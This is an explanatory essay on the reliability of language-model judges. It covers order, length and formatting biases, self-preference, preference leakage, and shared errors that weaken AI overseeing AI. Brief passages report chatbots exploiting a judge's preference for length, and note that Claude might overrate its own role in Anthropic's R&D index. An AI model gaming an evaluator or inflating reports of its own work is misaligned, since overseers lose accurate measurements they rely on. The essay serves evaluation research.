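All of these comparisons treat human judgment as the standard to match. That standard is right by definition when a company wants to know which of two chatbots its customers will like better. But human preference is only a proxy, and often a poor one, for whether a student model's answers are correct.

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers and experts compared answers, some with errors added deliberately. The study converted their votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Crowd workers' votes gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors 955, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. A model judge that copied these crowd workers perfectly would therefore have almost no ability to recognise a false answer. Experts were good at finding factual errors,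 though they missed some.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found a similar weakness in single overall scores, the usual way of collecting human opinions of a model. These scores gave too little weight to whether an answer was factual and faithful to its source. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that training a model on human preferences makes it sound more assertive. Both studies are old. Today's answers contain fewer obvious errors, but the errors that remain are harder for labellers to find.

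Models match non-experts better than they match experts. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because the same biases affect both. If a labeller and a model judge both prefer the more confident of two answers, they will agree more often whether or not that answer is right. A high agreement rate with crowd workers could therefore be a sign that the model shares their biases.

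People are also inconsistent, though how much depends on the task. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that on difficult questions people's verdicts changed for as many as 33% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Feng, Wang and colleagues argue that human labels are therefore a doubtful gold standard. Their evidence includes the 63% agreement between labellers on MT-Bench, which counts ties and comes from the same study that others cite for its "over 80%". Liu and colleagues mention that agreement was very low (an alpha of 0.07) when annotators compared summaries by GPT-3.5 with summaries by professional writers. This makes it difficult to say how far G-Eval's tendency to favour the GPT-3.5 summaries was an error.

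But noise in human labels does not always explain why a judge disagrees with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. When people agree that closely, a large gap between their ratings and a judge's must come mainly from the judge.

When a labeller's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's judgment. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If GPT-4 had noticed errors that the labellers overlooked, the agreement rate understates its accuracy. Among votes without ties, changing 34% of the disagreements would raise agreement from 85% to about 90%.

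However, the labellers saw opposing arguments only where they had disagreed with GPT-4. They might also have changed some of the votes on which they had agreed with it, had they seen arguments against those. A labeller may give way to a fluent explanation for the opposite verdict because it is persuasive, or out of politeness. Calling a judgment reasonable is also weaker than calling it correct, since two people can reasonably prefer different answers to the same question. A fairer test would show an independent expert the arguments for both verdicts, without revealing which came from GPT-4.

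## What besides quality changes a judge's verdict?

A judge that picks the longer of two answers may be right, because longer answers often contain more. To separate the effect of a feature such as length from the effect of content, researchers change only that feature and count how often the verdict changes. Order is the easiest feature to isolate because swapping two answers doesn't change their wording. Length and formatting are harder because an edit that adds words can easily add meaning.

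### Swapping two similar answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer the first question of each MT-Bench item twice, producing 80 pairs of very similar answers, and showed each judge every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured first place | Favoured second place |
|---|---|---|---|
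| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The prompt called the two chatbots Assistant A and Assistant B, so a judge might have preferred the name "Assistant A" rather than the first position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, which suggests that much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name. GPT-4's consistency hardly changed with the new names, but it fell to 51.2% when the prompt asked it to score both answers instead of choosing between them.

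Near-identical answers are a severe test, because a person might see no difference between them either. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same for 67.5% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and for 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Verdicts also stayed the same more often on mathematics and coding (86% of cases) than on writing (42%) or the humanities (36%). Zheng and colleagues point out that the steady verdicts on mathematics were not necessarily correct.

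A small addition to the Bradley–Terry model shows why order matters most for close pairs. If q_1 and q_2 are the qualities of the answers shown first and second, the probability that the first one wins is

σ(q_1 − q_2 + b),

where b is the judge's preference for first place. Take b = 0.8. Two equally good answers should each win half the time, but whichever comes first wins 69%. If one answer is better by 4, it wins 99% of the time in first place and 96% in second. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effect within a ranking model of this kind, so that it can separate the effect from the judge's view of the answers.

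### Order effects in current judges

*Reliability without Validity* measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the answer shown first. On MT-Bench, the bias was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen therefore chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time.

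Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its measured position bias is low. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first in 10% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 10%, its position bias is zero, although a fifth of its verdicts depend on the order. The study also measured how often order changed the verdict for 16 of the judges. The median was about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell. JudgeBench includes mathematics and coding, so the consistency that Zheng and colleagues found in those subjects may have come from clear differences between the answers rather than from the subjects themselves.

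Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the judges tested (0.992) and also the largest position bias, so a majority vote over several runs in the same order would reproduce the bias. These results come from a single prompt, with built-in reasoning switched off in the models that have it. Judges that reason first may behave differently.

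A judge's position bias can also vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of SummEval news summaries in which the order affected its verdict. When shown each pair in both orders, Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs and whichever came first in just one. Order affected DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdict on 142 pairs, and it favoured the second summary much less strongly.

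Pairs of identical answers are probably too easy a test for position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on such pairs and concluded that position bias is now negligible. In 2023, the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested always called identical answers a tie but failed badly when the answers were only similar.

When a rater scores one answer at a time, the order of answers can't affect the score. However, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a rater's scores still depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria. It proposes using different orders equally often and averaging the results.

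### What the remedies cost

Zheng and colleagues have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This prevents order from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judge calls and doesn't show which answer is better when the verdicts conflict.

In Soumik's results, the rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0% on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. The rule turns conflicting verdicts into ties, and a tie is never the right answer on this set, so every conflict counts as an error. A judge that sees only one order, chosen at random, gets about half of these conflicts right by luck. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points is roughly what we would expect if order decided its verdict on 22% of pairs. On MT-Bench, where people often vote for a tie, the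 same rule slightly raised all five judges' agreement with people.

Randomizing the order of the answers takes less computation because it needs only one verdict per pair. Over many comparisons, neither chatbot benefits from its position, but individual verdicts remain unreliable, and the measured gap between the chatbots shrinks, as it would with any random error.

Zheng and colleagues also put three examples of good judgments in the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same, which suggests that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. With the examples, GPT-3.5 switched from favoring the answer shown first to favoring the one shown second.

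A better prompt can reduce the number of conflicts between verdicts from the two orders. Soumik combined judging in both orders with a list of criteria and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, while judging both orders alone raised it only to 58.8%. Its share of ties was 12.5% with the combined prompt and 32.8% without it. GPT-4o gained less than a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement fell slightly. The prompt therefore needs testing on the judge that will use it.

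### Paying for extra words

To test the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted the new version before the old one, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%). GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%).

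Soumik applied the same idea to later models and added a control. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, almost three times as long but with no new facts. In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that evaluates content should prefer the complete answer to the cut one, but should not prefer the expanded answer to the original.

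All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases, but they differed on the filler. The share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter, was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12, a difference of six verdicts across 50 pairs.

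*Reliability without Validity*, however, found almost no link between length and verdict for any of its 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 throughout, and only 0.001 for the same Llama model that strongly preferred Soumik's padded answers. *Reliability without Validity* uses ordinary MT-Bench answers, which differ in many ways at once, while Soumik changes the length on purpose. A judge can show no overall link between length and verdict and still reward filler when little else separates two answers.

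A third measure, for cases where the right answers are known, is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies it to judges of images and text. The results of *One Bias After Another* (2026) allow the same calculation for reward models on school mathematics. An older model, DeBERTa, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one, a difference of 34 points in favour of length. Four newer models all did better when the correct solution was concise. For AllenAI's Llama-based model the difference was 25 points in favour of brevity, a bias that developers can introduce by overcorrecting for a preference for length.

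### Removing length by regression

The length of a chatbot's answers can greatly affect its score on AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chatbots. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against its ordinary answers, and its detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

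They then asked what the win rate would be if both chatbots wrote answers of equal length. Nobody can observe this directly, so they estimated it with a regression. The probability that chatbot m beats the baseline b on instruction x is

σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x ).

The first term is the general difference between the two chatbots. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the typical size of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. Tanh flattens for large values, so a thousand extra words count less than ten times as much as a hundred. The third term allows for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, which may affect the two chatbots differently.

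A chatbot's answers are longer than the baseline's on some instructions and shorter on others. If the chatbot wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to φ. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculate every probability. Suppose the first and third terms add up to −0.4, φ is 1 and the chatbot's answer is longer by one typical difference. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the judge prefers that answer with probability σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

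After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places in the ranking. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, though the gain could be chance (p = 0.07).

The regression doesn't show why longer answers win. If a chatbot writes more when it knows more, removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for its knowledge. Arena, the site that grew out of Chatbot Arena, acknowledges the same weakness in its correction for positive tone, which may be related to real quality. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects verdicts mainly through the amount of information in an answer. They propose comparing answers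 of similar length, which avoids estimating what the verdict would have been if the lengths had matched but still doesn't reward a chatbot for covering more.

The correction also created a weakness. When Dubois and colleagues deliberately spoiled most of GPT-4's answers, its win rate was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

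### Lists, headings and bold text

Formatting had a larger effect than length or order in Soumik's experiments. He presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Each score is an average over both presentation orders.

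Markdown might simply be easier to read, so two people compared 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of the same pairs, and the other four judges in 73% to 97%. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the most extreme judges chose markdown much more often than the annotators did.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's preference from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The combined prompt that brought Claude's verdicts closest to people's on MT-Bench did not reduce Claude's preference (0.73). A prompt can therefore improve overall agreement with people without reducing a particular bias.

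*From Lists to Emojis* found that models trained on preferences favour links, emojis, lists and bold text, and that biased data can create a strong preference even when it makes up less than 1% of the training data. Raters also tend to give lower scores to text in languages with little training data, according to work cited in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026).

These style preferences matter because they can lead judges to favor answers that are no better in substance. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found no correlation between judges' preferences and separate measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

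### Does the verdict change when the meaning does?

A judge that calls every answer acceptable could pass every test so far without reading the answers, because no change in order, length or formatting would change its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested construct validity, which requires a judge to keep its verdict when only the surface changes and to change it when the meaning does.

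Chen and colleagues had seven judges grade whether a scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. Some edits to the sentences changed only the format, tone or word order. Others widened the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, or made it more certain, for instance by replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". Three people labelled every edit without knowing which sentence was the original. The study kept 96 surface edits and 246 changes of meaning for which most of the three chose the intended label.

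They then chose a cut-off to turn each judge's grades into verdicts. A more sensitive cut-off catches more changes in meaning but also reacts to more surface edits, so they set it for each judge to leave the verdict unchanged for at least 90% of surface edits. On average, the verdicts held for 94.5% of surface edits but changed for only 31.9% of changes in meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most changes in meaning (56.1%) and Llama 4 Scout the fewest (9.3%).

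All seven judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more certain (38.3% against 26.2% overall). They did worst when an edit removed a hedge such as "may", which changed the verdict only 21% of the time. A developer comparing two student models with such a judge would see little penalty for the one that states uncertain findings as facts.

The seven judges were all small or inexpensive models, so the result may not apply to the strongest judges of 2026. Some used only a few different grades, so they may have detected a change without giving a different grade. The test also covers only one quality, whether a claim fits its evidence, which is subtler than whether a sum is right.

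The study also shows how hard it is to change length alone. Chen and colleagues had planned edits that added words without adding meaning. In their first attempt, the model that wrote the padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which are claims in themselves, and most annotators saw a change of meaning in 67% of the sentences. A filter cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description changes what a sentence claims. The researchers dropped these edits. Some of the "filler" in other experiments on length may also have been useful to readers.

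### When is it a bias?

People like long, well-formatted answers too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for length and markdown in the human votes of Chatbot Arena, which changed the ranking of chatbots. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking by human votes that corrects for the same features and for loading time. Chen and colleagues found that a simple program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could predict 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. A judge could therefore agree with many of those votes without assessing the content.

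Whether such a preference is a bias depends on what the verdict is for. Rewriting an answer in a formal tone should affect a verdict on its tone but not on its accuracy. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, so a company that wants to know which answer its customers prefer has no reason to ignore the numbering. Even then, a judge can favor formatting more than readers do. If readers choose the markdown answer in 57% of pairs and the judge chooses it in 97%, most of the difference is the judge's own preference.

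A judge's agreement with human preferences does not show that it assesses factual accuracy well. *Style Over Substance* found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately greatly improved the model judges' assessment of accuracy, but it did not significantly improve the crowd workers'.

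A judge's preference can also be harmless at first and become a problem once developers compete for high scores. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for its judge's preference for longer answers, because people showed a similar preference in the benchmark's data. Dubois and colleagues report that chatbots on the public leaderboard could then exploit this preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

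Correcting the test material can introduce a new bias. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models, limits the length of the better answers so that a model can't succeed by choosing the longer one. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter one is now right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, a similar set, pairs good and bad answers that are each written at three levels of style, so that good answers appear plain as well as polished. Surface features alone predict only 54.7% of its labels, so a judge can gain much less from relying on style.

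## Do judges favour their own answers and those of related students?

Developers often ask a judge to grade its own answers, or those of a student it taught. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for favouritism by comparing the win rates that model judges and people gave to six chatbots. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that judges favour themselves, because the judges also favoured some other chatbots more than people did, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the differences were small for the amount of data. A controlled test would have meant rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

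Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A high win rate alone is not evidence of it, because GPT-4 was probably the best of the six chatbots and an unbiased judge would also have picked its answers often. Comparing the judge's choices with people's votes accounts for differences in quality, but only as far as people judge quality correctly.

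Liu and colleagues found a similar sign of favouritism when they compared machine and human summaries. They took news articles that each had one summary by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, and grouped them by which summary annotators had preferred in an earlier study. G-Eval, their GPT-4 rater, agreed with the annotators to some extent, since it scored human-written summaries higher where annotators had preferred them than where they hadn't. But it gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average in every group, even where annotators had preferred the human-written ones. The gaps were small, with all averages between 3.75 and 4.

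Liu and colleagues call their study preliminary and offer two explanations. First, the annotators hardly agreed with each other. If their preferences were close to random, each group contained much the same mix of summaries, and a fair rater that found GPT-3.5's work slightly better overall would rate it higher in every group. Second, a model may use the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it grades. Because GPT-4 was rating GPT-3.5's summaries, the result concerns related models, or perhaps machine writing in general, more than strict self-preference.

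### Do models recognise their own writing?

A judge might prefer its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this idea with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2, all now outdated. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also supplied a human summary of every article. Each model then compared its own summary with another summary of the same article. In one test it had to pick the one it had written, and in the other the better one. The researchers gave the model each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities it gave to its own summary.

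GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models. A model's ability to recognise its own writing may depend on the kind of text. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with short fables in which GPT-4 did worse than both guessing and GPT-3.5.

All three models preferred their own summaries, and the researchers showed this without asking people which summaries were better. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's (invented figures). If both models applied the same standard, these probabilities would add up to 1, because a higher probability for one model's summaries means a lower one for the other's. Here they add up to 1.3, so on at least some pairs of summaries,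 each model favours its own more than the other model does. In the experiment, the sum was above 1 for every pair of models.

A sum above 1 could still arise because the models prefer different kinds of summary. A model that favours short summaries will write short ones and then prefer them, whether or not it recognises them as its own.

To test whether models favour their own text because they recognise it, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both were right over 90% of the time. Versions that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. It held when the researchers trained a model on one of the two collections of articles and tested it on the other.

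The researchers tested whether fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, which would justify the preference. When they compared summaries written before and after fine-tuning, judges slightly preferred the earlier ones, excluding a few runs that produced nonsense. As a second check, they fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line.

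The second check is less reassuring than it looks, because both measures come from the probabilities a model gives to its two options, and training models to recognise their own text made them more confident in such choices. If a model leans slightly towards its own text on both questions, training that makes it more confident will raise both scores, even if neither causes the other. The results for single pairs are also mixed. Before fine-tuning, the correlation on XSUM between recognising a summary and preferring it was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for Llama 2 (Kendall's tau). After training on 500 XSUM examples, it rose to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell to 0.58 for Llama 2.

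Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove causation. They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

The more recent *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges score models' selections, so writing style could not influence the result. When judges were not told who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. After adjustment for selection quality and each judge's strictness, judges scored their own selections slightly lower than others'. When labels were added, judges gave equally good selections higher scores if they were labelled as their own and lower scores if they were labelled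 as someone else's, whoever had made them. The labels did not name any model.

Liu and colleagues suggested that models favour their own work because they write and grade by the same standard. If so, some preference should have remained without the labels, but none did, at least in this task. Telling a judge who wrote an answer can evidently change its score, so hiding names is an easy precaution. However, ordinary text still carries its author's style, and GPT-4 could identify its own summaries nearly three-quarters of the time without any names.

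### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Researchers can check this when the correct answers are known. Suppose a judge and a rival model answer the same questions, and only the judge is right on 30 of them while only the rival is right on 10. A perfect judge would pick its own answer on 30 of those 40 questions, or 75%. Suppose this judge picks its own answer on 27 of the 30 it got right and 6 of the 10 it got wrong, or 82.5% overall. Comparing that rate with an even split would overstate the judge's favouritism, because it is only 7.5 points above a perfect judge's rate.

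Even the six bad verdicts may have nothing to do with favouritism. The judge got those questions wrong, so it may lack the knowledge to see why the rival's answer is right, and it might have accepted the same mistake from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to tell the difference, the Evaluator Quality Baseline. It compares how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answers with how strongly it favours wrong answers from another model of similar ability, known as the proxy. The measure is

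T = average of [ s(own wrong answer) − s(proxy's wrong answer) ],

where s is the strength of the judge's preference for the answer and the average runs over the test questions. Self-preference counts as established only if T is reliably above zero.

In the example, the judge chose its own wrong answer on 6 of the 10 questions. If it also chooses the proxy's wrong answer on 5 of the 10, T is 0.1, and most of the apparent favouritism comes from the difficulty of the questions. With ten questions, a difference of one verdict could easily be chance, so a real test needs many more questions.

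The measured bias depends on which model is used as the proxy. A proxy closely related to the judge may make the same mistakes in the same style, so the judge may favour its answers too, and the measurement would then miss some of the bias. A very different proxy may make mistakes that this judge easily detects, which would make the bias look larger than it is.

A wrong verdict is equally harmful to a developer who only wants correct verdicts, whatever its cause, but different causes need different remedies. Replacing the judge with an unrelated model of similar ability should reduce self-preference, but it does little if the questions are too hard for models of that ability.

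Ground truth is easiest to get in subjects such as mathematics. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that a large study from the same year concentrated on such tasks, and studies open-ended ones instead, where developers rely on judges most. For these tasks, someone has to estimate the quality of each answer separately, and an error in that estimate can look like bias in the judge or hide real bias. *Beyond the Surface* also explores whether changing the style of the answers or a model's post-training data can reduce self-preference.

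Giving the judge the correct answer seems to remove most of the problem. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) studied questions whose answers are phrases in a given text. Four models answered the questions, and seven judges marked the answers against the correct ones. Under the strictest definition, self-preference meant that a model accepted its own answer while all six other judges rejected it. The study found no self-preference bias and attributed this to the clear reference answer, which leaves a judge little room to favour itself.

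The strict definition could miss some bias, because it excludes any case where another judge makes the same mistake, and several of the judges were related models, such as Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. The study therefore also used two other thresholds. It tested separately whether judges favoured answers by other models in their family, and found this preference even weaker than self-preference.

Such a reference is useful only if it comes from a reliable source other than the judge. In Chi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the reference answers it used as a judge, so the same error could appear in both the reference and the verdict.

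### Students of the judge

Developers can avoid having a model grade its own answers by choosing another judge, but it is harder to avoid a judge related to the model that wrote the student's training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) found, across several models and benchmarks, that judges favour students trained on data from related models. It counts the judge and the model that wrote the data as related if they are the same model, if one inherits from the other, or if both belong to the same family.

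Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 as both teacher and judge. For Vicuna and for the student models of Chi and colleagues, the teacher and judge were different OpenAI models. An inherited relationship between judge and teacher could arise if a company further trained an open model and used the new version to judge students taught by the old one. Chaganti avoided the problem by using judges from companies that had not supplied the teachers.

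The favouritism probably works through style, since students quickly copy a teacher's style and judges' ratings depend on style as well as substance. A judge that favours its own style should also favour a student that writes the same way, even if the student has a different name and base model.

This helps to explain why Li and colleagues consider preference leakage harder to detect than other known biases. Swapping the order of two answers reveals position bias, and a developer can tell from the model names when a judge is grading itself. In preference leakage, the judge and the student are connected through the student's training data. A developer knows which model taught its own student but often cannot find out where a competitor's training data came from. Hiding the students' names does not help either, because the judge is responding to the text of their answers.

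A developer with two teachers can test, without any ground truth, whether they favour their own students. It trains two copies of the same base model on the same instructions, student A with teacher A's answers and student B with teacher B's. Each teacher then judges the two students' answers. Suppose teacher A prefers student A in 60% of comparisons and teacher B prefers student A in 45%. Both teachers judged the same answers, so their quality cannot explain the 15-point gap.

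The Bradley–Terry model from the discussion of order effects turns this gap into an estimate. Let d be the real difference in quality between student A and student B, and let ℓ be each judge's bonus for its own student. Student A then wins with probability

σ(d + ℓ) when teacher A judges, and σ(d − ℓ) when teacher B judges.

Setting these equal to 0.60 and 0.45 gives d ≈ 0.10 and ℓ ≈ 0.30, so the bonus is about three times the real difference between the students. Without the bonus, student A would win σ(0.10), or about 53%, of comparisons.

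This calculation assumes that both judges give the same bonus. If only teacher A is biased, teacher B's 45% is the fair figure and student B is better. The developer cannot tell from the two verdicts alone which case applies, and so also needs votes from people or from a judge unrelated to either teacher.

Preference leakage distorts results most when a judge is used to compare sources of training data. If a developer uses GPT-4 to judge whether GPT-4 or Claude wrote the better training set, the result may mainly reflect GPT-4's bias towards students trained on its own data. Comparisons between two students of the same teacher are safer, because the bias raises both scores. It may not cancel completely, since it could raise the score of the student that imitates the teacher more closely by a larger amount.

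Benchmarks can have the same weakness. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. If the judge favours its own answers, every chatbot loses some points, which hardly affects the ranking. But a chatbot trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers would probably lose fewer points and so rank higher.

### Mistakes that judge and student share

A judge can accept a student's mistakes without favouring the student. If both models wrongly treat Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, the judge will accept that answer from the student or from any other model.

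Suppose a student and a judge each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, so the judge is wrong on one fifth of the questions the student gets wrong. If both are wrong on 12% of questions, that share rises to three fifths.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Only the student wrong | 16% | 8% |
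| Only the judge wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Student's errors on which the judge is also wrong | 20% | 60% |

Suppose the judge accepts only answers that match its own, and that the judge and student give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. Compare two equally accurate judges grading a student that is right 80% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent of the student's, it accepts 68% of the student's answers, and about 6% of those are wrong. If they share errors, it accepts 84%, and about 14% of those are wrong. The judge with shared errors therefore gives a higher grade and accepts three times as many wrong answers.

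Two models can give different wrong answers to the same question. If a judge's own answer for the capital of Tanzania is Arusha, it would correctly reject Dar es Salaam, but for the wrong reason. The number of questions both models get wrong is therefore an upper limit on the number of wrong answers the judge accepts because it makes the same mistake. For questions with only two possible answers, the limit is exact.

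*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure of how similar two models are. It has to adjust for chance because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two models that are each right on 95% of questions must both be right on at least 90%, even if they share no mistakes.

Kappa makes such an adjustment using only whether each model was right or wrong. In the example with shared errors, the two models are both right or both wrong on 84% of questions, compared with 68% expected by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.50. With independent errors, it is zero. CAPA also uses the probabilities that models give to their answers. A developer with black-box access usually cannot see these probabilities, but can still count joint errors on questions with known answers.

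The count needs a fairly large test, because only the student's errors are informative. A student that gets 20% wrong makes about 100 errors on 500 questions. If the judge also gets 60 of those questions wrong, the true share of the student's errors that the judge shares could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

Goel and colleagues examined similarity for models that judge and models that label training data, and how it changes as models become more capable. Their title gives their conclusion, that great models think alike and that this undermines the use of AI to oversee AI. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but if they are right, more of those mistakes may be ones that a strong student also makes. In the example above, if a judge were wrong on only 15% of questions but both it and the student were wrong on 10%, the judge would be wrong on half of the questions the student gets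 wrong. It would then let through more of the student's errors than the independent judge.

Shared mistakes also limit what tests for favouritism can show. If a judge and a proxy give the same wrong answer, comparing them correctly shows no self-preference. The judge can therefore pass the test and still be a poor check on a student that has learned the same mistakes. A second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

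### Claude's ratings of work at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, which comes from its R&D Automation Index, so Claude was rating work it had taken part in.

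According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index draws on internal records, including Slack messages, and uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it does it all autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

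Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no standard method for measuring how much of the work AI does, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The self-preference experiments don't show how large that risk is here, because their judges decided which text was better, while the index measures how much of a task the AI did. A model could overrate its own role or miss human decisions that were not in the written records.

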